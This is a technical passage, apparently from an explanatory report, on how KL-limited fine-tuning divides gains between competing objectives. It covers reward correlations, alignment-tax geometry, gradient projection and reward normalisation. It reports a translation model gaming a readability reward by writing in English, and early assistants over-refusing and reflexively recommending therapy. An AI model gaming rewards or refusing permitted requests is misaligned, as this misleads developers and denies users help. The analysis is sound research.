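A reward's spread affects its share of the divergence because the weights apply to each point of reward. When one reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the other has a standard deviation of 1, equal weights give them 6.4 and 1.6 nats, respectively. Multiplying a reward by a constant therefore changes its share, even if the weights stay the same.

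Correlation between objectives changes their total gain as well as how it is divided. At a correlation of +0.5, many of the responses that help one objective also help the other, so both do nearly as well as they would alone. At −0.5, much of the movement towards one objective undoes progress on the other, yet both still gain 2 standard deviations. Because the same movement affects both objectives, the nats cannot be assigned to one or the other.

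An objective can also fall without anyone training against it. If it correlates at −0.5 with the trained objective, it drops by 2 standard deviations while the trained one rises by 4. In the model, giving the trained objective a weight of 2 and the neglected one a weight of 1 holds the neglected one exactly at its starting value, and reduces the trained objective's gain only from 4 to 3.46.

The same algebra gives the smallest distance that achieves any chosen list of gains g:

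K = ½ gᵀΣ⁻¹g

For two objectives and a fixed divergence K, the outermost achievable gains form an ellipse. Its upper-right edge is the Pareto frontier, where neither objective can improve without worsening the other. If the objectives are independent and have equal spreads, the frontier is an arc of a circle, with a radius of 4 standard deviations when K is 8 nats.

### Correlations between real objectives

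*HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a dataset for training reward models in which annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. If the same correlations held among a base model's responses to one prompt, training for helpfulness alone to a divergence of 8 nats would raise correctness by 3.8 standard deviations, coherence by 2.0, complexity by 0.7 and verbosity by 0.2.

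The effect on style depends on how the annotators judge. In the earlier HelpSteer dataset, verbosity correlated with helpfulness at 0.26, which would make the trained model one standard deviation wordier. The spread of scores also differs between attributes. In the newer dataset, the standard deviation was 1.27 points for correctness and 0.70 for complexity, close to the two-to-one ratio in the example above.

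These projections show the direction of each effect better than its size, because the correlations pool responses to many prompts and the scores cannot go above 4. The average correctness score was already 2.96, so it could rise by only 0.8 standard deviations.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, measured covariances within prompts during training and proved a small-step version of the division formula. A small KL-penalised update changes objective i in proportion to Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ), which is again (Σw)ᵢ. Their result does not assume normally distributed rewards, so the formula gives the right initial direction in many more cases than it gives the right final gain.

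In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to follow explicit constraints, be helpful and be concise, with each reward between 0 and 1. Helpfulness had an average covariance of only 0.0003 with the combined reward, and the covariance was negative on 42% of the training prompts. By the end of training, constraint following had risen by 0.19 and helpfulness had fallen by 0.04. The fall was only slightly larger than the variation between runs (0.03), so the results are stronger evidence that helpfulness failed to improve than that it declined.

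### Errors in the reward also take a share

The error in a proxy reward acts as one more objective in the sum. In the normal model, an error that is independent of the true reward and has the same spread uses 4 of the 8 nats. The true reward then rises by 2.83 standard deviations instead of 4. Averaging four reward models with independent errors would halve the error's spread and raise the gain to 3.58.

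Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version that does not assume normally distributed rewards. The policy trained on the proxy is the ideal policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(error/β), then renormalized. At β = 1, overrating a response by one point makes it 2.7 times too likely relative to a correctly rated one. At β = 0.2, the factor is 148. They also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the true reward and its ideal level at a rate of 1/√n, if the models' errors average to zero. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

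A shared error of this kind could accidentally determine the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding a constant to the score of every refusal would not change the score differences within these pairs, so the standard training loss for reward models would stay the same. But it would multiply the tilted policy's odds of refusing by exp(constant/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest also training on judgements of how much better one response is than another. Comparing helpful answers with refusals would also help, because the loss would then depend on the constant.

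### The cost of rare behaviours

Some objectives, such as never revealing a password, are closer to rules than to scores. Suppose the base model follows a rule in a fraction p of its responses. The closest policy that always follows it is the base model conditioned on compliance, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Its distance from the base model is −ln p nats, as for perfect accuracy in the earlier discussion of forgetting. Making a behaviour certain requires 0.69 nats if the base model shows it half the time, 4.6 nats if it shows it 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it shows it one time in a million. With a limit of 8 nats, fine-tuning can make a behaviour certain only if the base model shows it in at least about one response in 3,000.

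Following several rules together requires a divergence of −ln of the probability that the base model follows all of them. If the rules are independent, this equals the sum of the divergences they require separately, so one rule that the base model follows 1% of the time and four that it follows 50% of the time would require 7.4 nats. The total is less than the sum if the base model tends to follow the rules together, and more if it seldom does.

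A fine-tuned model that is allowed a few failures can stay closer to the base model. Raising a behaviour from 1% to 90% takes 3.8 nats, and raising it to 100% would take another 0.8. Fine-tuning cannot reach exactly 100%, because a fine-tuned model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a forbidden response always remains possible (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*). Kim, Thonet and colleagues also prove that, if P ≠ NP, then for some combinations of base model and rule, no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce the filtered model.

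One recommended method is to fine-tune a model to approximate the filtered model, then discard any response that breaks the rule. Discarding responses from the base model itself would give exactly the filtered model, but if only 1% of its responses followed the rule, it would take 100 attempts on average to get one that did. A better approximation needs fewer attempts.

Training can also use more distance than the rule requires. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the filtered model, but Dymetman argues that a network that cannot represent the filtered model tends to concentrate on a few correct responses instead. In a toy example, three of five possible responses are correct, with a combined base probability of 50%. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same response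 88% of the time.

The more varied policy is 0.44 nats from the base model and the concentrated one is 1.22. When β is below about 0.06, the concentrated policy scores higher on the training objective because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh the penalty on the extra distance. The closest policy with the same 98% accuracy is only 0.60 nats from the base model. About half of the concentrated policy's distance therefore contributes nothing to accuracy, and under a fixed budget that half would be unavailable to other objectives.

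### Objectives that matter on different prompts

These calculations all concern a single prompt. When the budget is an average over prompts, an objective that matters on only a few of them can make large changes there while using little of the budget.

Suppose safety matters on 5% of prompts and requires a divergence of 20 nats on each. This uses 1 nat of an average budget of 8. The remaining 7 nats go to the other 95% of prompts, which can each move 7/0.95 = 7.37 nats. Because the gain grows with the square root of the distance, these prompts lose only 4% of what they would have gained with 8 nats each. If safety mattered on 20% of prompts, the others would have 5 nats each and lose 21%.

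A single β does not automatically produce the intended split. If rewards are normally distributed, the distance on each prompt is proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. Using 20 nats on safety prompts and 7.37 on the rest would therefore require the combined reward's standard deviation to be about 1.65 times as large on safety prompts as on the others. A separate ceiling of 8 nats on each prompt would rule out the 20-nat change, but safety training would then not reduce the distance available for other prompts.

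The example assumes that the model can change its answers to the safety prompts without changing its other answers. If it also starts refusing harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, it moves further from the base model on the other prompts and becomes less helpful there.

### Where the normal assumption fails

Some evidence supports treating rewards as roughly normal. Gao and colleagues measured gold scores that initially rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues found that reward optimisation behaved much like choosing the best of several normal draws. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that rewards are not usually normal, and the division formula can then be wrong in either direction.

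When rewards are jointly normal, tilting shifts their averages but not their covariances, so one formula works at every distance. With other rewards, the covariances change as the model moves away from the base model. Lu and Jiang analyse a prompt with only two possible responses, where the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p) and p is the probability of one of them. The covariance almost triples as p rises from 10% to 50%, then shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%.

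The normal formula can have large errors for yes-or-no behaviours. Making a behaviour certain when the base model shows it half the time requires a divergence of 0.69 nats. With the behaviour's standard deviation, the formula predicts a gain of 0.59 at that distance, but the probability can rise by only 0.50. If the base model shows the behaviour 1% of the time, making it certain requires 4.6 nats, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.30 when the true gain is 0.99. This does not contradict the upper limit that Mroueh proves, because the σ in that limit is more than three times the standard deviation of such a rare event.

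Two objectives can also conflict without being correlated. Suppose a style score is highest for answers of medium length, and the base model's answers are spread symmetrically around that length. Training for longer answers could then lower the style score, even though length and style have zero correlation and the formula therefore predicts no effect. A shift of 4 standard deviations in length would make almost every answer too long. If the style penalty grows with the square of the distance from the best length, the average penalty would become 17 times as large.

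The exact covariance formula covers all these cases, and developers can estimate it from the base model's responses before fine-tuning. The estimates are less reliable at small β, where a few high-scoring responses dominate the average.

Heavy-tailed rewards cause a more basic problem. The average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so no tilted policy exists. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty may give no protection in this case. They also showed that the same failure can occur when optimisation is modelled as conditioning on a high proxy reward, so it is not specific to KL.

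Covariances also did not detect some declines in Lu and Jiang's training runs. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, although its covariance with the combined reward was negative on almost no prompts. On a summarisation dataset, coverage of the source fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, although the covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts.

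Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to their law describing only one small step. That may not be the whole explanation, since they measured the covariances throughout training. Another likely cause is that each response's probability can change independently in the formula, while a real network changes them all through the same weights.

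## Three ways objectives can hinder each other

When training improves one objective and another falls behind, developers usually call it a trade-off. The cause may be competition for a limited budget of divergence from the base model, conflict between the desired responses, or interference between weight updates. Increasing that budget remedies only the first problem.

Objectives compete when the same answer can satisfy both but each uses some of the limited divergence from the base model. Suppose a developer wants every answer to name a source and end with a one-sentence summary. If the base model does each in 10% of its answers, independently, making one habit certain takes 2.3 nats of divergence and making both certain takes 4.6. With a budget of 2.3 nats, the developer must choose one habit or accept that neither will appear in every answer.

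Conflict occurs when the best response for one objective is bad for the other. If a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door, the most useful answer gives the steps, while the most harmless one withholds them. Letting the model move further from the base model cannot resolve this conflict, because no answer can do both.

Interference occurs when two objectives require compatible outputs, but the weight updates for one make the model worse at the other. For example, training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs may make it worse at algebra, even though the refusals don't require any change to its algebra answers. A policy that refused those requests and answered algebra problems as before would diverge from the base model only on the refusals. Training may fail to reach this policy because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

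### Objectives as directions

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes competition and conflict with one geometric model. The alignment tax is the ability a model loses as a side effect of alignment training. Young treats training as a shift δ in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes from the text. Safety and capability each correspond to a direction in the space of these representations, and the gain in either is how far δ moves the representation along its direction.

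The KL penalty limits the size of the shift. For a small shift δ, KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction. Young simplifies this by treating all directions as equally sensitive, so the limit becomes a maximum length B for δ, called the perturbation budget. If F is the identity matrix, a KL limit of K nats gives B = √(2K), so a limit of 8 nats gives B = 4.

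Let α be the angle between the safety and capability directions. A shift that changes capability by ΔC uses that much of its length along the capability direction, which leaves at most √(B² − ΔC²) at right angles to it. Safety benefits from both parts, so the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This curve is an ellipse. Young also defines a tax rate τ, which for a single capability is cos²α. The table shows the results for B = 4, where the largest possible safety gain is always 4.

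| Angle | τ | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gain with capability fixed | Largest equal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +2 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −2 | 3.46 | 2 |
| 180° | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from setting ΔS equal to ΔC, which gives B cos(α/2). By the half-angle identity, cos(α/2) = √((1 + cos α)/2). Replacing cos α with a correlation ρ gives √((1 + ρ)/2), the fraction of its solo gain that each of two equally weighted objectives keeps in the Gaussian model. The two models agree because both maximise linear gains under a quadratic limit on distance. But the Gaussian model uses correlations between scores across responses, while Young uses angles between directions inside the network, and these correlations and angles need not match in a real model.

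The paper contains no experiments. Young notes that several earlier findings fit the geometry but does not count them as evidence, because any theory that ranges smoothly from full trade-off to independence would fit them too. Young's theory also covers only small shifts and assumes that a straight direction can represent each objective.

### The meaning of angle zero

At α = 0, the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. A safety gain brings an equal loss of capability at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. This contradicts Young's description of an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which a safety gain lowers capability by almost the same amount.

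The tax rate probably explains the error, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate does correctly give the safety gain available when capability must stay exactly the same, B√(1 − τ). This gain is zero at angle zero only because the constraint also prevents capability from improving. In another of Young's results, which has the right sign, a capability improvement that points partly towards safety adds to the safety gain.

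Young proposes measuring τ for each capability before training to predict which ones will suffer, but τ omits the sign of the cosine. With B = 4 and safety at its maximum, a τ of 0.25 is consistent with capability either rising or falling by 2, so developers would need the cosine itself to tell which.

Young also says that the trade-off vanishes at 90°. Maximizing safety at that angle does not reduce capability, but a developer who wants to raise both must still divide the limited distance from the base model between them. The two objectives compete for that distance without conflicting. Conflict adds to the loss only at angles wider than 90°.

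### Holding a capability fixed

The same geometry applies to two alignment objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when training must leave some capability unchanged. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two objectives, and let a and b be their cosines with the capability. Once the capability is fixed, the cosine between what remains of the objectives is

cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

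Statisticians know this as the partial correlation, the correlation that remains after controlling for a third variable.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have ρ = −0.25, and reasoning has a cosine of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.5 with harmlessness. With B = 4, training for harmlessness alone raises it by 4, lowers reasoning by 2 and lowers helpfulness by 1. If reasoning must stay fixed, cos θ becomes zero. Training for harmlessness then raises it by 3.46 without lowering helpfulness, because the two objectives conflicted only through reasoning.

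Holding a capability fixed can also create a conflict between two objectives. If the objectives have ρ = 0 and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the capability, both would raise it. Removing that shared direction leaves them partly opposed, with cos θ = −0.33, and the largest equal gain falls from 2.83 to 2.

Young concludes that fixing a capability always improves the frontier between two objectives when a and b have opposite signs. But Young measures each gain as a fraction of what the objective could achieve alone under the same constraint. In absolute terms, a constraint can only remove options, so it cannot improve the frontier. In the reasoning example, the largest equal gain is 2.45 with or without the constraint. The fraction rises from 61% to 71% only because the constraint lowers the maximum each objective could achieve alone from 4 to 3.46.

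The claim can also fail for the relative gains. With ρ = −0.5, a = 0.6 and b = −0.1, holding the capability fixed changes the cosine from −0.50 to −0.55, which worsens the conflict. Young's proof assumes that dividing ρ − ab by a number below one makes it larger, but this is true only when ρ − ab is positive. The exception matters because strongly conflicting objectives are the most likely to make ρ − ab negative.

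### Measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

The classic measurements come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for which Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply.

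Reward models trained on only one of the sets did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so a score below chance means that what a model learns from one set is often the opposite of what the other requires.

The conflict was milder for larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models do this better. If so, part of the measured conflict came from applying one rule to two kinds of prompt, and that part disappears when a model can tell them apart. The objectives still conflict on prompts where both apply.

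Young's theory offers another possible reason why size helps. Unrelated features overlap by chance when a network fits many of them into a limited number of dimensions. For random directions in d dimensions, the expected squared cosine is 1/d, so 100 unrelated capabilities would add about 0.024 to the tax rate at d = 4,096 and half as much at twice the width. A wider network would still have the overlap that comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation.

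Adding an objective does not always cause a conflict. Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on a mixture of summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness data, and these models performed as well on each type of data as models trained on that type alone.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in the assistants. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusals are easy to learn and score well on harmful requests. Because crowdworkers had marked the worse reply, the data also gave little guidance on excellent replies to these requests, such as explaining what is wrong with the request and trying to change the user's mind. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

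A tight divergence budget probably did not cause this failure. Bai and colleagues generally used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and the KL was typically below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. In their reward model, a lead of 0.1 points means people would prefer the higher-scoring reply only about 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

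Counting conflicting labels can exaggerate how much two objectives conflict. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better summary was the longer one in 60% of 92,858 pairs. Two unrelated objectives would disagree on 50% of pairs. If quality and brevity are jointly normal, 60% disagreement corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31. In the Gaussian model, each objective would then keep 59% of the gain it would get alone, compared with 71% if the two were independent. Each label also covers only two summaries, so a third could be both short and good.

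### Conflicting gradients

The way objectives are combined can make one of them worse. Training follows the gradient, the direction in weight space that improves an objective fastest. Suppose the gradients for two objectives are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Their equally weighted average is (1.5, 0.5). A small step in this direction improves the first objective but harms the second, because (1.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) = −1. A small step towards (1, 2) would improve both. The average harms the second objective because the first gradient is much larger.

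Sometimes no small change to a model's weights improves every objective. The model is then at a Pareto-critical point. With two objectives, this happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero. A distant set of weights might still be better for both objectives.

RACO, the method Chen and colleagues propose, starts from the weighted average of the gradients. It then searches within a limited radius of that average for the direction that most improves whichever objective would improve least. On its own, this correction tended to favour the objective the user had weighted less, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight.

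Chen and colleagues tested RACO by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two objectives for summaries, quality and brevity. When the objectives had unequal weights, two methods that add the losses generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense. RACO improved both, as measured by how strongly the model favoured the better or shorter summary in held-out pairs. Some of the apparent conflict between quality and brevity therefore came from the update rule.

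The advantage was smaller on helpfulness and harmlessness. With equal weights, a language model judge that prioritized harmlessness preferred RACO's responses in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the trained model and the competing method. Three of the eight win rates were below 50%.

### Removing interference by projection

Gradient projection is meant to keep safety training from disturbing other abilities. Suppose a small step along (1, 0) in weight space would change the loss on mathematics problems and a step along (0, 1) would not. If the safety gradient is (3, 4), projection removes the component along (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4). To first order, the projected update doesn't affect mathematics, and it improves safety 80% as much as an unprojected update of the same length.

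Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply projection to the inputs of each layer. Their method, NSPO, which Niu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the starting model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K (unrelated to the budget K).
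2. Compute KKᵀ and find its eigenvectors, which are the independent directions in which the inputs vary. Each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs use that direction.
3. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, which the general tasks hardly use.
4. Project every safety gradient onto those directions before updating the weights.

If a layer with weights W receives an update Δ for which ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK. The layer's outputs on the recorded examples stay the same, so the next layer receives the same inputs. In practice, the protection is approximate because the retained eigenvalues are small but not zero. It extends to other tasks only if they use similar directions.

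The researchers trained instruction-tuned models on safety data alone, using GRPO without a KL penalty. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful responses fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark stayed at about 75%. W-DOOR, which trains towards safe responses and away from harmful ones, also reached 0.5% on HarmBench, but its MATH accuracy fell to 37%. That level of safety did not require a loss of mathematical ability. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NSPO reduced harmful responses on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, but the model's win rate on a test of instruction following fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

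Niu and colleagues also compared projection with a KL penalty. GRPO without a penalty made the model safe but damaged its general abilities. Adding the penalty protected those abilities but made the model much less safe, while NSPO largely preserved both. GRPO calculates the penalty on the safety prompts, so the penalty restrains the model on the prompts where it has to change to become safe, and protects mathematics only indirectly.

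In a visualisation, NSPO also appeared to move the weights further than either version of GRPO. If damage to old abilities depended on total weight movement, NSPO should have done the most harm. The comparison with the penalty is harder to interpret because the paper gives the GRPO coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients on general tasks to decide which directions to protect. The method, OGPSA, measures one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful answers. It then subtracts from each safety gradient its component in the plane these two define. Because the gradients change during training, OGPSA remeasures them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

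The table shows scores for two instruction-tuned models before safety training, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and after the same training with projection. Higher is better on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B: before | Ordinary | Projected | Llama 8B: before | Ordinary | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
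| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

For Qwen, projection recovered nearly all the lost instruction following with little change in safety, which is strong evidence of interference. For Llama, it recovered just over half of the loss, but the model also refused fewer toxic requests from WildChat, so some of that recovery may reflect weaker safety training.

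The choice of protected examples affects the results, sometimes in unexpected ways. With DPO on Qwen, protecting only helpfulness gave a SimpleQA score of 1.9, while protecting only truthfulness gave 3.2. Yet in supervised fine-tuning, protecting only school mathematics raised the score from 0.8 to 3.4. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection probably protected something more general, possibly willingness to answer, since the safety training used refusals as its target responses. Sun and colleagues describe interference as only one cause of the alignment tax.

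Projection has a similar limitation to Young's tax rate. It removes the component along a protected direction whether that component would harm the general task or improve it. When the safety and capability directions align, projection removes a change that could have improved both.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer whose model falls short on one of two objectives could use the definitions to diagnose why. This diagnostic is inferred from the definitions and is not an established procedure.

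The developer can first retrain with a lower β and the same reward weights. If human judges find that both objectives improve, the divergence budget was limiting them. They may still partly conflict, since partly opposed objectives can both gain from a larger budget. To check for this, the developer can train each objective alone to the same KL as the joint run. If objectives with equal weights and spreads keep well under 71% of their solo gains when trained together, they probably conflict. If one objective falls when β is lowered, the likely causes are conflict, interference or overoptimisation of a flawed reward.

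The next step is to search the base model's own responses for any that do well on both objectives. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 summaries of a post are both accurate and short enough. The objectives are then compatible on that prompt, and always producing such a summary would take about −ln 0.005 = 5.3 nats. If the budget is smaller than this, competition can explain the shortfall. If none of the 1,000 qualifies, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and always producing such a summary would then take more than 5.8 nats. A person could then try to write a suitable summary, to check whether such responses are impossible or just rare.

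Finally, the developer can compare these responses with the trained model's. If the model has moved 8 nats from the base model on that prompt and still seldom writes a summary that is both accurate and short, neither conflict nor a lack of divergence explains the failure. The training may just be inefficient, since reinforcement learning falls short of best-of-n even with one reward. Interference is more likely if the same algorithm does well on each objective separately but poorly on both together, especially if gradient projection restores performance on the missing objective at the same KL.

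A drop in performance is easier to diagnose on prompts unrelated to the training. If safety training makes a model worse at algebra, the likely cause is interference, because the model could have kept the base model's better algebra answers without any divergence on those prompts.

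## Setting the shares with reward weights

When objectives compete for a limited divergence from the base model, a developer can favour one by giving its reward more weight. Weighting rewards is the most common way to train for several objectives at once. The result also depends on each reward's scale, its correlation with the other rewards and how easily the model can increase it, so a weight of 0.2 does not give an objective 20% of the divergence or of the improvement.

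### One sum and one penalty

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the standard procedure, multi-objective RLHF:

1. Collect separate human judgements for each objective, such as which of two replies is more helpful and which is less harmful.
2. Train one reward model on each set of judgements.
3. Choose non-negative weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to one.
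4. Fine-tune the supervised model, which serves as the base model π0, to maximise E[Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0).
5. Repeat step 4 with different weights to obtain models with different trade-offs.

Because a single penalty covers the whole sum, only the ratio of the weights to β matters. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so the weights can sum to one without loss of generality.

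Even in the simplest case, where the rewards are normally distributed, independent and equally spread, each objective's share of the divergence is proportional to the square of its weight, not to the weight itself. Its gain is proportional to its weight. With a total of 8 nats, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the two objectives 7.5 and 0.5 nats, and gains of 3.88 and 0.97 standard deviations. The major objective would have gained 4 standard deviations alone, so including the minor one reduces its gain by only 0.12.

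Changing the weights also changes the total divergence if β stays fixed. Suppose β is 0.25 and the two rewards are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Training for either objective alone then produces a divergence of 8 nats and a gain of 4 standard deviations. Equal weights produce only 4 nats and a gain of 2 on each objective, because the rewards partly average out in the weighted sum. Lowering β to about 0.18 would raise the divergence to 8 nats and the gain on each objective to 2.83. A frontier traced at one β can make balanced models look worse than they would at the same distance as the specialised ones.

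### Scale as a hidden weight

A reward's spread also acts as a weight, which is why equal weights led to a split of 6.4 and 1.6 nats in the earlier example. GRPO does not correct this if it adds the rewards before normalising them. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average total reward from the response's total reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

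Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

They saw the consequences when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in simple English. When the target language was Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after.

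### Normalising each reward before the sum

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group and adds the results. With this change, only 5.6% of the outputs were not in Chinese. Fixing the reward by adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language worked even better, lowering the figure to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. With the penalty, a language model judge rated the two methods' translations almost equally. The main fault was a readability score that a model could raise without translating, and the rewards' unequal scales made training exploit it more.

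Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, then normalise the weighted sum again across the whole training batch. They argue that adding the rewards before normalising them, as GRPO does, discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, there are two yes-or-no rewards, and the worse response earns neither. GRPO assigns advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better response earns one reward or both. Before the batch step, GDPO assigns ±0.71 if the better response earns one reward and ±1.41 if it earns both.

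In their tool-calling experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The advantage was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, later compared the two methods on programming, training four sizes of Qwen model with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

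Hu and colleagues' own method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It sums the rewards as usual and changes only the divisor, so that rewards with large scales don't determine it. (In their worked example, one of three rewards supplied 91% of the variance.) All responses to a prompt share the same divisor, so the method changes how strongly each prompt affects the model, but not the relative weights of the objectives on that prompt. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to better balance may therefore come from better step sizes.

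Normalisation also changes the effective weight on each point of reward from w to w/σ, where σ is the reward's standard deviation, as Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. In GDPO, σ differs between prompts, so when a safety reward barely distinguishes between answers to a question about recipes, normalisation magnifies the small differences, along with any noise in them. In the normal model, a normalised reward that is independent of the others uses w²/(2β²) nats on every prompt, whether the differences it measures are important or trivial.

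Rare objectives can still receive little of the total signal. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealised GDPO normalisation, the strength of a reward's signal across the batch is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward is active. A reward is active in a group if it differs between the responses. If correctness varies in 80% of groups and safety in 10%, correctness supplies eight times as much signal. To correct this, the paper sets the weights according to these shares. With exact optimisation, the correction would be unnecessary because each prompt would reach its own optimum however rare it was. With limited training, a real network may learn the rarer objective more slowly.

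### Correlated and easy rewards

Correlation between rewards can make their weights almost irrelevant to how much each one improves. Suppose two normalised rewards have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. By the division formula, their gains are in the ratio 1.4 to 1.3, so the reward with twice the weight improves only 8% more than the other. Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether this needs correcting depends on what the developer intends. If the weights express the value of each reward, the ordinary sum is right, and any improvement in one objective that comes from improving another is a bonus.

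They also tested a correction that removes the correlations between the rewards before applying the weights. With three rewards for tool calling, it raised the average training reward by 3.8% relative to GDPO, but accuracy on held-out problems was slightly lower. When two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger, the correction gives the lighter one a negative effective weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), so training pushes against that objective. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correlation was about 0.98, the lighter-weighted formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

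The difficulty of an objective matters too. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and another for length. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

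The tilted policy may explain this. The original model stayed within the limit on 14.4% of its AIME answers. If β were 0.1 and length were the only reward, this would rise to 99.97% with a weight of 1, 96% with 0.5 and 67% with 0.25. When the model can earn a reward almost every time, a wide range of weights gives nearly the same result.

Changing the reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gave credit for a short answer only if it was correct. The table shows the results on AIME.

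| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length credit only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
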